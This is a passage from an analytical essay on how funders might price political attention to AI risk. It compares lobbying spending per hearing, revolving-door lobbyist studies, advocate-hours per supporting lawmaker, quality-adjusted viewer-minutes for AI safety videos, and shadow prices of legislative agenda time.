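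The mix also changes over time. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, contrasts two Senate hearings. In May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed licensing AI systems and creating new regulators. The May 2025 hearing was called "Winning the AI Race", and the committee's chairman wanted to remove restraints on the industry. An average price counts the two hearings equally, though an advocate of licensing might have paid to prevent the second.

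The safety groups' own spending doesn't fit the price of $2.6 million a hearing either. The Action Fund's entire 2025 lobbying budget would have bought about an eighth of a hearing, yet members of Congress brought up loss of control of AI at a House hearing that year. Either someone else's money produced that attention or it cost far less than the average.

### What the money pays for

Part of the problem is that clients pay lobbyists for much more than attention. Lobbyists draft bills and amendments, and they keep clients informed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* quotes one person as saying that so many organisations hire lobbyists because they "want to be in the know". Lobbyists also try to block measures. In 2025 lawmakers dropped limits on chip exports from the annual defence bill after Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lobbied against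 them.

Some lobbying clients pay to avoid attention. A Senate committee had planned to question the chief executives of Meta and Alphabet about child safety in July 2026. According to Issue One, the White House intervened to spare them, and the companies' access had secured that protection. If so, lobbying prevented a hearing, and dividing the year's spending by the remaining hearings would make each one look more expensive.

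Suppose, for illustration, that clients spend $70 million of the $130 million on monitoring and drafting, $20 million on getting hearings and $40 million on preventing them. The $20 million produces five hearings that Congress wouldn't otherwise have held, and the other 45 would have happened anyway. The $40 million prevents ten. Getting a hearing then costs $4 million, and so does preventing one. Both cost more than the $2.6 million average, which divides all the spending by all 50 hearings.

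Bills are another kind of attention, and POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. A funder could divide the lobbying money among bills instead of hearings, but adding the price of the bills to the price of the hearings would count every dollar twice.

Lobbying disclosures don't break spending down by issue. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a firm files a quarterly report for each client that lists its lobbyists, the issues, the bodies they lobbied and the total the client paid, as the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* (2026) explains. Anthropic's second-quarter total of $1.97 million, for example, covered export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement, an Energy Department programme and AI in health care. An even split would put about $330,000 towards safety standards, but the true figure could be almost anything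 up to the full total.

One lobbying executive told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client" because AI now affects all of them. Counting every such client's whole fee as AI spending inflates the $130 million. But the figure also excludes in-house lobbyists and advice that doesn't legally count as lobbying, which lowers it. For example, one defence company gets help with its AI messaging from a lobbying firm that isn't registered to lobby for it, so nobody has to disclose the fee. The economist Mirko Draca and his co-authors have begun comparing registered lobbyists with unregistered ones to find out how much lobbying goes undisclosed.

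### The next hearing and the average one

Even a perfect breakdown would give an average price, and a funder needs the cost of one more hearing. Suppose the number of hearings rises with lobbying money according to

$$n = c\,S^{\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\beta$ is roughly the percentage by which hearings increase when spending increases by 1%. Differentiating gives the cost of one more hearing:

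$$\frac{dS}{dn} = \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{S}{n}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the next hearing costs $2.6 million, the same as the average. If $\beta$ is 0.2, because committees have few open slots and the easy hearings have already happened, the next one costs $13 million.

Nobody seems to have estimated $\beta$ for AI hearings, and comparing spending with hearings over several years wouldn't give a reliable answer, because companies lobby more when Congress is already paying attention to them. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, arguing that AI companies are spending so much because Americans want accountability and regulation. If he is right, attention is causing a good deal of the spending. A sudden wave of concern could then raise lobbying budgets faster than the number of hearings, so the calculated price of attention would rise even as attention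 became easier to get.

Political attention was very easy to get in September 2026. Safety groups didn't have to pay a lobbying firm for the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's warning. If ten extra hearings followed, this method would value them at $26 million, though nobody would have spent that money, or saved it unless they had been planning to pay for ten hearings. The attention might still be extremely valuable, but the cost of lobbying doesn't measure that value.

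A lobbying fee doesn't measure what the client gets for it. A company that pays $100,000 expects at least that much benefit to itself, but it may be wrong. Studies of legislation are better evidence than invoices of whether lobbying changes laws. Even when a client gets its money's worth, the fee doesn't show what the same attention is worth to someone worried about human extinction.

### What a lobbyist loses when a senator leaves

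The closest thing to a market price for access comes from lobbyists who used to work for members of Congress. Their clients might be paying for their knowledge of policy or for their friendships with people in power, and the two are hard to separate because the same person has both. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates them by looking at what happens when a senator leaves office. Former aides who have become lobbyists keep their knowledge of policy but lose their connection to a sitting senator.

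The three economists used the federal disclosures to track individual lobbyists' revenue and matched former congressional staff to the politicians they had worked for. When a senator left, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked in that senator's office fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and lasting. According to a column on an earlier version of the research, *“Revolving Door” Lobbyists* (2010), the typical loss was $177,000 a year and persisted for at least three years.

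Lobbyists' revenue dropped abruptly when the senator they had worked for left, which makes the lost connection the likely explanation. If the cause were that weaker staff tend to work for politicians whose careers are already fading, revenue would have declined gradually before the departure. The losses were larger when the departing politician was more powerful. Connections to senators were worth more than connections to representatives, and LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* reports an even larger effect for members of committees that control taxes and spending. McCrain's *Cashing In On Connections*, a separate study, found that the lobbying industry pays former congressional staff hundreds of thousands of dollars extra, depending on whom they know.

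This is much better evidence than dividing total spending by hearings, because it measures the marginal effect of losing one connection while the lobbyist's expertise stays the same. Prices have risen by about half since 2010, so $177,000 then is around $265,000 now, or about 0.8 of a researcher-year. At that rate, $2.6 million would pay for about ten such connections for a year.

The $177,000 is not the price of a hearing, because it is revenue from a whole year's work for various clients, and the study doesn't count the meetings that the connection produced. To use invented numbers, each extra meeting would cost about $13,000 in current money if the connection brought 20 a year, and $53,000 if it brought five. Some clients may also have moved to lobbyists with friends still in office, so the lobbyist's loss doesn't mean that politicians as a group paid less attention to anyone. The figures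 also cover clients of all kinds, and a senator might be more or less receptive to a trusted former aide's warning about human extinction than to the same aide's views on a tax credit.

### Press coverage at advertising rates

Public relations firms had a similar problem long before anyone tried to price attention to AI. They got their clients into newspapers without buying space and wanted to show what the coverage was worth. Many used advertising value equivalence, which valued coverage at what an advertisement of the same size would have cost.

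Watson (2012), in *Advertising value equivalence*, traced the practice back to at least the 1940s and quotes a worked example from a 1947 textbook. Newspapers had printed 169,629 column inches about "Company X" in a year. At an average advertising rate of $1.06 an inch, the coverage was worth

$$169{,}629 \times \$1.06 = \$179{,}806.74.$$

The textbook writers then suggested halving the total, to almost $90,000, to allow for unfavourable mentions and for articles that were only partly about the company. Later practitioners often multiplied the value by 2.5 to 8 instead, on the theory that readers trust articles more than advertisements. Watson cites a review that found no objective research to support the multipliers.

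A founding member of the British public relations institute warned against the practice as early as 1949. Twenty years later the textbook writer Frank Jefkins pointed out that no company would have bought the same amount of the same space for advertising. Another objection was that the equivalence works in only one direction, since a company can't buy an advertisement in space that a newspaper has set aside for articles.

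In June 2010, 92% of delegates at an industry summit in Barcelona backed the standards now known as the Barcelona Principles. These rejected advertising equivalents on the grounds that they "measure the cost of media space" and don't help anyone decide what to do next. The 2025 version, reproduced in Open University Business School's *Barcelona Principles 4.0*, calls the measure invalid and tells practitioners to evaluate communication by its outcome and impact.

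The same objections apply to hearings. Counting a hearing on beating China as if it were one on loss of control is like adding up column inches regardless of tone. Almost nobody would spend $2.6 million to get the example hearing, just as Company X wouldn't have bought 169,629 column inches. The conversion also works in only one direction, because committees don't sell hearings. The advertising version is better in one respect, since newspapers did charge $1.06 an inch, while nobody has ever charged the $2.6 million. But lobbyists do try to get politicians' attention, so their fees have some connection to what a funder wants to price.

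Practitioners kept using the measure long after Barcelona, and in 2017 AMEC, the industry's measurement association, had to launch another campaign to end its use (AMEC, 2017). AMEC's *Communication and PR Academics Support Call to End Use of AVEs* estimated that up to a third of practitioners worldwide still used it. Watson attributes this to the measure being cheap and quick, and to managers liking results in dollars. Funders like results in dollars too, so they could easily keep using a lobbying-cost equivalent after its caveats are forgotten.

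### A check on the order of magnitude

The best case for the method is that it can catch wildly wrong estimates. The prices for the example hearing range from $1.8 million to $13 million depending on the assumptions. Even with a range that wide, anyone who priced a hearing at $10,000 or $1 billion would still need to justify the figure. Likewise, if an advocacy group with three staff said it had generated $100 million worth of attention to AI, that would equal more than three quarters of what all lobbying firms earned from AI in 2025.

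It can also test how much free attention might change a neglectedness estimate. Take the earlier invented example, with $300 million a year for alignment research, $30 million for governance work and a tenfold advantage for the next governance dollar. Suppose 5% of AI lobbying concerns catastrophic risk, another invented figure, and use the lobbying-cost equivalent as a stand-in for the value of officials' time. That adds $6.5 million to the governance total, and the advantage becomes

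$$\frac{300}{30 + 6.5} \approx 8.2.$$

Counting the entire $130 million that lobbying firms earned from all AI issues would still leave governance's advantage at about 1.9. Erasing the advantage would take $270 million, more than twice as much. On this measure, a funder who ignored official attention would have overstated the case for governance but still been right to favor it.

The conclusion holds only if lobbying fees reasonably reflect what the attention is worth. They might greatly overstate its value, because so much of the money goes into opposing regulation. They could also greatly understate the value of attention that no lobbyist could have bought, such as the alarm in Congress in September 2026. To include that kind of attention, a funder would need some measure of what officials themselves put in, starting with their hours.

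## Pricing attention by the time it takes

A researcher-year is about 2,000 hours of one person's work. The staff-time equivalent of political attention is the number of working hours that officials or advocates put into it, for example in a hearing or a briefing. If people could count those hours, they could compare political attention with research time without converting either to dollars.

Officials spend hours on an issue, advocates spend hours getting them to, and members of the public spend minutes watching or reading about it. People have tried to count all three. In researcher-years, the total is

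$$T = \frac{1}{2000}\sum_i w_i h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the number of hours from people of type $i$, and $w_i$ is how much one of their hours counts compared with a researcher's. Simply adding up hours sets every weight to 1, so a minister's hour counts the same as an intern's.

### Officials' hours

The example hearing takes 400 hours of staff time, which is a fifth of a work-year. At an illustrative $75 an hour, it costs $30,000, or about 9% of a researcher-year at $324,000. The share is smaller in dollars than in hours because a researcher-year at that price costs $162 an hour, more than twice the staff rate. Both figures are small next to the hearing's lobbying-cost equivalent of $2.6 million, which is about 87 times the staff cost.

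The $30,000 at least corresponds to salaries that somebody would pay. But hours are an input, so a disorganised committee that took 800 hours to prepare the same hearing would appear to have given the subject twice as much attention.

The hours officials actually spend are hard to find, because governments publish lists of meetings and not timesheets. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. The group campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, and it published the count in November, so it doesn't cover the full year. Google alone had ten of the 84 meetings with industry, while all of civil society had 12.

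If each of the 97 meetings took two officials an hour, plus two hours of preparation in total, the meetings took 388 hours of staff time, slightly less than the example hearing. But the Commission was in the last stages of negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so its officials must have spent far more time than that on the subject. A list of meetings with lobbyists leaves out the time they spent drafting, negotiating and talking to each other.

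The lists can also miss meetings. Integrity Watch EU, a public database of lobbying, added the Commission's meetings with management-level staff only in April 2025 (Kergueno, 2025, *New data, more corporate access?*), so its earlier data leaves out the managers who handle much of the detail.

The split between industry and everyone else is probably more reliable than the total, and it doesn't seem to be unique to AI. Euronews (2026) reported a newer count of lobbying meetings across 16 Commission departments, in which 90% involved corporate interests and 8% civil society.

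European Parliament records also allow a direct estimate of AI's share of one kind of official attention. Corporate Europe Observatory found 12,924 registered lobbying meetings in 2023 up to mid-October, and 277 of them (2.1%) mentioned AI in their title or a related field. AI meetings peaked at 67 in March, when members of the Parliament proposed obligations for general-purpose AI.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the congressional staff who work on AI. The closest figure comes from ControlAI (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). By March 2026 it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices, about one in six, but an office can agree to a briefing without having anyone assigned to AI.

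Suppose one aide in each of the 535 members' offices spends 5% of their time on risks from advanced AI. That adds up to 53,500 hours a year, or about 27 work-years, which costs $4 million at $75 an hour. In the earlier invented example, adding this $4 million to the $30 million for governance reduces governance's advantage over alignment from tenfold to 8.8-fold. Eliminating the advantage would take $270 million of staff time, or 1,800 work-years, which is more than three full-time aides in every office.

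Valuing official time at the cost of employing staff therefore barely changes a neglectedness estimate. The estimate could change a lot if members' hours count for much more than their aides' hours, because members have very few hours to give. *Money and Access* (Langbein 1986) used records from 1977, when a House commission observed how 92 randomly chosen members spent a working week. On average, they worked 54 hours and spent 37 minutes of that in their offices with representatives of organised groups. Thirty-seven of the 92 members had no such meetings that week.

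The records are almost fifty years old and leave out committee chairs, phone calls and events. But if the average is still roughly right, a half-hour briefing on AI would take up most of the time a typical member gives to all organised groups in a week. Members who received more money from political action committees (groups that collect and distribute campaign donations) spent more time with organised groups, even after Langbein allowed for seniority, party and the length of the working week. She cautioned that her results suggest that money buys access but don't prove it.

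### What a supporting lawmaker costs in advocate time

Advocates know how many people they employ, so their hours are easier to estimate. ControlAI reported that, with fewer than 15 staff in total, it signed up more than 110 British lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026, about half of those it briefed. Most of them hadn't heard from the group before, because it began by writing to every member of Parliament without an introduction.

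A later comparison, co-written by lgonza, a pseudonymous member of a volunteer group called Torchbearer Community, put the number at 125 by May 2026. Ninety-three of them sat in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. All had signed a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. About three of ControlAI's staff worked on persuading British lawmakers, so over 16 months they put in about four advocate-years:

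$$\frac{3 \times \tfrac{16}{12}}{125} = 0.032 \text{ advocate-years per supporter.}$$

That is 64 hours, or eight working days, per supporter. If an advocate-year costs the same $324,000 as a researcher-year, each supporter cost about $10,400, and the money for one researcher-year would pay for about 31 supporters.

Those figures count only ControlAI's three advisers. If all 9 to 15 staff are counted, each supporter took 0.10 to 0.16 advocate-years, or $31,000 to $52,000. That is too high, because the staff also worked on media coverage and on campaigns in other countries. The true figure is probably in between, since the advisers needed managers and an office to do their work.

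The comparison covered ControlAI and eight other British campaigns, recording how many supporters each recruited, how long it took and how many staff it had. Two of the eight recruited councillors or voters, and a third was a group of MPs with no outside staff. The table shows the other five, with advocate-years per supporter based on the staff who dealt with Parliament.

| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | Staff working on Parliament | Advocate-years per supporter |
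|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 0.03 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 0.02–0.04 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 3–5 | 0.03–0.06 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 0.08–0.17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 0.35–0.58 |
| Results UK (global poverty) | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 0.64–0.85 |

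lgonza and a co-author concluded that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. The claim about speed depends on who counts as a lawmaker. ControlAI signed up 94 a year, ahead of the 87 that the People's Pledge managed, but only 70 a year in Westminster. On efficiency it is level with Zero Hour and the People's Pledge. The two oldest groups look expensive partly because the calculation applies one staffing estimate to their whole history, and they did much more than collect names.

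It is still impressive that ControlAI matched the best of these campaigns, because the others started with big advantages. Polls showed 61% of the public in favor of an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour began after Parliament had already adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and an issue few politicians had heard of.

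The comparison calls for some caution because Torchbearer works with ControlAI, some ControlAI staff helped found it, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft, all of which the post discloses. The co-authors also chose the eight campaigns, and they picked well-known and fairly successful ones, which if anything puts ControlAI at a disadvantage. The supporters in the table also agreed to different things. The 412 MPs in the Big Ask only signed a parliamentary motion, which committed them to nothing, though that campaign ended with a climate law.

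Some of the 125 would probably have signed anyway. The post reports more than 160 meetings and a 48.5% success rate for meetings with politicians who weren't already supporters. If all 160 were with different politicians who still needed persuading, the meetings account for about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would have signed by email or before their meeting started, and some of them may have needed little more than a request. Counting only the 78 raises the time per signature to 0.05 advocate-years.

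The time per meeting varies between countries too. The British team spent about 50 hours of advocate time on each meeting. In Canada, one person met 100 lawmakers in nine months, or about 15 hours each. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices over nine months, or about 20 hours per office. These averages come from small teams, so they are a weak basis for predicting what a much larger budget would do, such as the $50 million a year for which ControlAI has published an estimate. Advisers added in London, for example, would compete with the existing ones for the same politicians.

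### The same email from a donor

The results of an hour of advocacy also depend on who the advocate represents. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* tested this in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In each of 191 congressional districts, CREDO recruited about a dozen members who had donated to political campaigns. It then emailed each representative's office to ask for a half-hour meeting, and followed up once if nobody answered.

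The emails differed by a few words. Sixty-four randomly chosen offices read that the visitors were local campaign donors, and 127 read that they were local constituents. Everything else was the same, including CREDO staff's scripted replies to questions.

| Who the office offered | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
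| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Calling the visitors donors got them meetings with more senior people. It didn't get them more meetings, and the small difference in the last row could easily be chance. The percentages in the first row represent only three of 127 offices and eight of 64, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but Kalla and Broockman calculated that a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

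The constituents' emails are slightly better on a plain count of hours. If a meeting with a member or chief of staff is worth $w$ times a meeting with anyone else in the office, constituents get $0.024w + 0.543$ per email sent and donors get $0.125w + 0.391$. Donors do better once $w$ exceeds about 1.5. Their emails are worth about twice as much as constituents' at a weight of 10, and more than four times as much at 100.

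ControlAI's count of congressional offices has the same problem, since a briefing adds one to the total whether it is for a representative or a junior aide. In Britain the group mostly met backbench MPs and peers, who have no government job. lgonza reports that ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI over roughly the same period, and that ControlAI attended about one of them. At the department responsible for AI, industry had 8.7 meetings for every one with anybody else.

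More access doesn't necessarily mean more support. Only nine legislators cosponsored the chemical bill during the experiment, at equal rates in the two groups. Kalla and Broockman said that was too few to show whether the meetings had any effect, and some offices that never answered the emails cosponsored the bill anyway.

### Minutes of the public's time

Advocates also try to reach politicians through their voters, and online video has made the audience's time very easy to count. In Abramovitch and Chen's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), the aim was a public measure of cost-effectiveness for AI safety work, like the ones charity evaluators use for global health. They began with videos because the numbers were available, and proposed the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

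$$\text{QAVM} = V \times L \times p \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m.$$

Here $V$ is the number of views, $L$ the length of the video in minutes and $p$ the average fraction of it that people watch. The first three terms give the total minutes watched. The others are weights that the evaluator must supply.

- $Q_a$ is the quality of the audience. A random person counts as 1, and most audiences fall between 0.1 and 100. An audience consisting only of the US president might count as a billion.
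- $Q_f$ is fidelity, meaning how well the video conveys an important message. The average video by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who explains AI safety, counts as 1, and most relevant videos fall between 0.01 and 10.
- $Q_m$ is alignment with the evaluator's own values, from 1 for the message they most want to spread to −1 for its exact opposite.

Abramovitch and Chen divided each channel's quality-adjusted viewer-minutes by its cost. They counted a market salary for unpaid workers as a cost and subtracted advertising income. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 hours. The best were AI Species and The Cognitive Revolution, both of which earn money from their videos. Rational Animations, which makes elaborate cartoons, had the most views but came eighth because it had spent more than all the others combined.

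For comparison, they estimated that paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 8 minutes, or 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience. The estimates for these alternatives exclude the cost of making the video.

At those rates, the $324,000 that pays for one researcher-year would buy between 405 and 810 work-years of quality-adjusted video watching. That much watching doesn't replace the work of 400 researchers, so measuring both in years does little to make them comparable.

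The data were also unreliable. Abramovitch estimated the minutes watched for channels that hadn't sent him figures, and usually assumed that viewers saw a third of each video. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, pointed out that the figure for his TikTok clips was too low by a factor of ten. He also thought his YouTube channel deserved a quality weight of 2.7, not the 0.2 it received in the ranking. Trazzi has an interest in that weight, but nobody can show that he is wrong. Miles, whose videos were the standard for judging everyone else's, calculated that errors in the figures for his costs and viewing had understated his cost-effectiveness at least twelvefold.

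80,000 Hours released two long videos on AI risk in 2025, which cost $0.11 and $0.39 per hour watched. It guessed that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The first video therefore cost between $0.33 and $33 per equivalent hour of reading. 80,000 Hours considers even the worst case reasonable value compared with its other programmes, but it has no good data on whether the videos change what viewers do.

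People quickly drop the weights when they use the number. Mox, which planned a fellowship for twenty makers of AI safety videos, told prospective applicants that a dollar yields about 120 viewer-minutes, and called this "attention arbitrage". That figure isn't adjusted for who is watching or what they learn.

Trazzi's main objection is that people can watch a video without acting on it. In May 2025, Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, released a video asking viewers to email their representatives about AI using a tool made by ControlAI. Viewers sent more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, a rate of 2.5%. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations got 1.4 million views, but according to Trazzi it led to many fewer emails. He attributes the difference to Siliconversations making the request the whole point of its video. The formula would give the Rational Animations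 video far more credit, unless its weights corrected for this.

He suggests multiplying views by the share of viewers who take the requested action, instead of by minutes. This measure is closer to what a funder wants, but he worries it would be short-sighted, because some videos start people on a career change that takes years. Emails are also only an early step toward changing policy. lgonza reports that ControlAI's British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which the group credits with directly winning five to ten signatures. That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails for each supporting lawmaker. At the same rate, the Siliconversations video would have won one or two lawmakers.

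Adding up minutes also assumes that the hundredth minute is worth as much to a viewer as the first. Dickens suspects that the value falls steeply. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts on a one-minute video, while people do act on long podcasts and books. Both may be right if the first minute tells people that the problem exists and it takes a few hundred more to get them to act, in which case no single price per minute will work.

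### The weights decide the answer

The 400 hours for the example hearing don't include the time of the members of Congress who attend. If 20 members stay for two hours each, they add 40 hours, and the staff-time equivalent then depends almost entirely on how much a member's hour counts compared with an aide's.

| Weight on a member's hour | Weighted hours | Researcher-years, hour for hour | Cost at $75 an hour |
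|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 0.22 | $33,000 |
| 10 | 800 | 0.4 | $60,000 |
| 100 | 4,400 | 2.2 | $330,000 |
| 1,000 | 40,400 | 20 | $3.0 million |

A weight of about 860 would reproduce the lobbying-cost equivalent of $2.6 million, so anyone can make the two methods agree by choosing that weight. The billion points for the president lead to a larger figure. If the 535 members of Congress together count as much as the president, each has an audience weight of about 1.9 million. With the other two weights at 1, the 2,400 minutes that members spend listening are worth about 4.5 billion quality-adjusted viewer-minutes, which would cost $15 million to $30 million at YouTube rates.

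I can't find a good source for the right weight.

Salaries don't help compare the value of a member's time with an aide's, because a senior aide can earn about as much as the member they work for. Scarcity seems more promising, but it depends on who is asking for the meeting. For constituents in the CREDO experiment, meetings with a member or chief of staff were about 23 times rarer than other meetings, while for donors they were only three times rarer.

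The alignment weight $Q_m$ can be negative, so it can account for attention that does harm, which lobbying costs can't. A third of the members of Congress on Roe's list cared only or mostly about beating China to AGI. If an hour with one of them counts as −0.5 and an hour with anyone else on the list counts as 1, the average is 0.5, half what a simple count would give. A funder who thinks that racing China is the greater danger could choose −2 instead and get an average of zero.

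Even with perfect weights for seniority, an hour of listening and an hour of research produce different things. An hour-long lecture to 200 students takes up 200 hours of listening, but that doesn't make it equivalent to 200 hours of research. The lecture might matter more or less than the research, depending on what the students do afterwards. Likewise, the value of a briefing that takes an adviser 50 hours and a politician one hour depends on whether the politician later does anything differently. Adding the 50 hours to the one mixes the work put into the meeting with the attention it obtained.

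Counting supporters avoids some of this, since a signature is at least a result. But people can sign with very different levels of conviction. ControlAI's statement attributes the warning about extinction to scientists and company leaders, and asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. Someone could sign it while thinking that extinction is very unlikely. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and 11 other MPs co-sponsored it. Dividing the same four advocate-years by those 12 MPs gives a third of an advocate-year each, ten times the figure for a signature.

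Support can also disappear. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election, mostly through no fault of its advocates. Any price per supporter needs to account for how long supporters stay in office and keep caring about the issue.

Hours are still quite useful for comparing similar work. If two teams both brief backbench MPs on AI and ask them to sign the same statement, a funder choosing between the teams can reasonably compare how many advocate-hours each needs per signature. The comparison is much weaker if one team briefs ministers instead, and almost useless if one team studies how to detect deception in language models.

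The $75 an hour also covers only the committee staff's pay, not the value of the work they gave up. The hearing on loss of control cost far more than $30,000 if the staff would otherwise have spent those 400 hours on a hearing that led to a law, and less if they would have spent them on something nobody needed.

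## Pricing attention by what it displaces from the agenda

A hearing uses staff hours and also a morning that the committee could have spent on another subject. Agenda space, the limited slots and hours a legislature has for dealing with issues, is hard to expand, so giving some of it to one issue usually takes it from another. This makes it possible to price attention by what it displaces, without invoices or timesheets. The shadow price of a day of floor time (the time a whole chamber spends debating and voting) is the value that would be lost if the chamber had one day fewer.

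### The price of a day

Suppose a majority leader decides what a chamber votes on and has $T$ days. Bill $i$ takes $t_i$ days and is worth $v_i$ to her. She can pass part of a bill, which takes a proportional part of the time and brings a proportional part of the value. If $x_i$ is the fraction of bill $i$ that she passes, her problem is

$$\max \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i t_i x_i \le T, \quad 0 \le x_i \le 1.$$

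Let $\lambda$ be the price of a day, so that a bill worth $v_i$ that takes $t_i$ days has a net value of $v_i - \lambda t_i$. She passes the whole bill if it is worth more than $\lambda$ per day and drops it if it is worth less. At the right $\lambda$, the bills she passes take exactly $T$ days, so $\lambda$ equals the value per day of the marginal bill.

For example, suppose a legislator has five days and three bills that take two days each. Bill A is worth 12, B is worth 10 and C is worth 4, or 6, 5 and 2 per day. She passes A, B and half of C, for a total of 24. With four days she would have no time for C, so a day is worth 2.

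| Days available | What she passes | Total value | Lost if she has one day fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C | 26 | 2 |
| 5 | A, B, half of C | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | A, B | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | A, half of B | 17 | 5 |
| 2 | A | 12 | 6 |

Now suppose a new bill needs three days and is useless unless the whole of it passes. It leaves her only two days for everything else, enough for A alone, so it displaces 24 − 12 = 12. That is twice what a rate of 2 a day would give, because that rate holds only for the first day, which displaces half of C. The other two days displace all of B, which is much more valuable.

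The price is also less smooth when bills can't pass in part. If C is all or nothing, the leader passes A and B and leaves the fifth day empty. She loses nothing if that day is taken away, but she loses 10 if a second day is too, because B no longer fits.

All these values are the leader's own and may not reflect a bill's public benefit. In *The Strategic Construction of the Legislative Agenda*, Bussing (2021) argues that leaders in the US House weigh the advantage of a sharp contrast with the other party, individual members' legislative wishes, and routine business such as spending bills. He found, for instance, that a fast procedure for uncontroversial bills systematically favors majority members at risk of losing their seats. A leader can therefore place a high value on a day of floor time because a member in a close race needs a bill with their name on it.

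### Opponents who can only delay

The leader in the example knows how long each bill takes, but in the Senate her opponents partly decide that. Even after senators have voted to end debate, opponents can insist on another 30 hours of it. Republicans used such tactics to make the Affordable Care Act take up more than a month of the Senate's time.

Fong and Krehbiel (2018), in *Limited Obstruction*, modelled an opponent who can delay a bill but can't stop it. A session has two periods. The opponent announces which bills he will let through in one period and which he will drag out to two, and the leader then picks what to pass. They illustrate the model with the last weeks of the 2010 session, using made-up values.

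| Bill | Value to the leader | Value to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DISCLOSE Act, on campaign spending | 6 | −5 |
| Repeal of "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", on gay people in the military | 5 | −3 |
| New START, a nuclear arms treaty | 3 | −1 |

Without delays, the leader would pass the DISCLOSE Act and the repeal, gaining 11. If the opponent drags out everything, she passes only the DISCLOSE Act, so she gains 6 and he loses 5. He loses only 4 if he lets the repeal and the treaty through quickly, and she accepts because those two together give her 8. The Senate did approve the repeal and the treaty without much delay, although most Republicans opposed both, and the DISCLOSE Act never passed. Fong and Krehbiel offer this example as an illustration, not a test of the model.

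In the same example, the value of session time to the leader depends on the opponent, even when her own valuation of the bills stays the same. Without delays, she would lose 5 if the session were cut from two periods to one, because she would pass only the DISCLOSE Act. With delays, she would lose all 8, because the opponent could drag every bill past the end of the session. And if he disliked the DISCLOSE Act by only 3, he would no longer offer the swap. She would pass that act alone, and the second period would be worth 6.

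An opponent can also lower the value of what a bill displaces. In another of their examples, the leader values three bills at 5, 4 and 2, and the opponent values them at −6, −3 and 2. If the third is a bill on loss of control that both sides mildly like, then without delays it could get a slot only by displacing the bill worth 4 to the leader. With delays, the opponent would never let the bill worth 4 through alongside the leader's favorite, so the bill on loss of control would displace nothing and fill time that the leader would otherwise have lost.

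Bipartisan AI bills might therefore displace less from a leader's agenda than their place on her list suggests. AI bills that one party strongly opposes are in a worse position. Fong and Krehbiel found that in longer sessions, delay usually displaces the leader's secondary priorities but not her top one, and AI safety is unlikely to be anybody's top priority outside a crisis.

Their conclusions depend on opponents being able to use up the leader's time. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda-setter who can make one proposal after another, fitting each to the policy left by the last vote. She gets her favorite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial policy.

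### Paying for a slot with concessions

Čopič and Katz (2007), in *Auctioning off the Agenda*, treat floor slots as goods in an auction where the only permitted bids are changes to the proposals. People who want a slot can't legally buy one, but they can offer the person who controls the schedule a bill that she likes better.

In their simplest case, each of two committees can propose moving policy on its own subject away from the status quo of 0. Both committees want both policies to go up. The Speaker wants both to go down, and her loss is the squared distance between the outcome and her ideal of −1 on each subject. There is one agenda slot. If it goes to a committee regardless of what the committee proposes, then for one set of preferences in their example, either committee would move its policy up by 1, raising the Speaker's loss from 2 to 5.

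If the Speaker picks the proposal, the committees undercut each other. When one proposes a move of 0.5, the other can win the slot with 0.4, since the Speaker prefers the smaller change. The first then offers 0.3, because it would rather have a small change on its own subject than a larger one on the other's. This continues until neither proposes any change, so neither gets what it wanted from the slot. The Speaker's loss stays at 2, so control of the slot is worth 3 to her.

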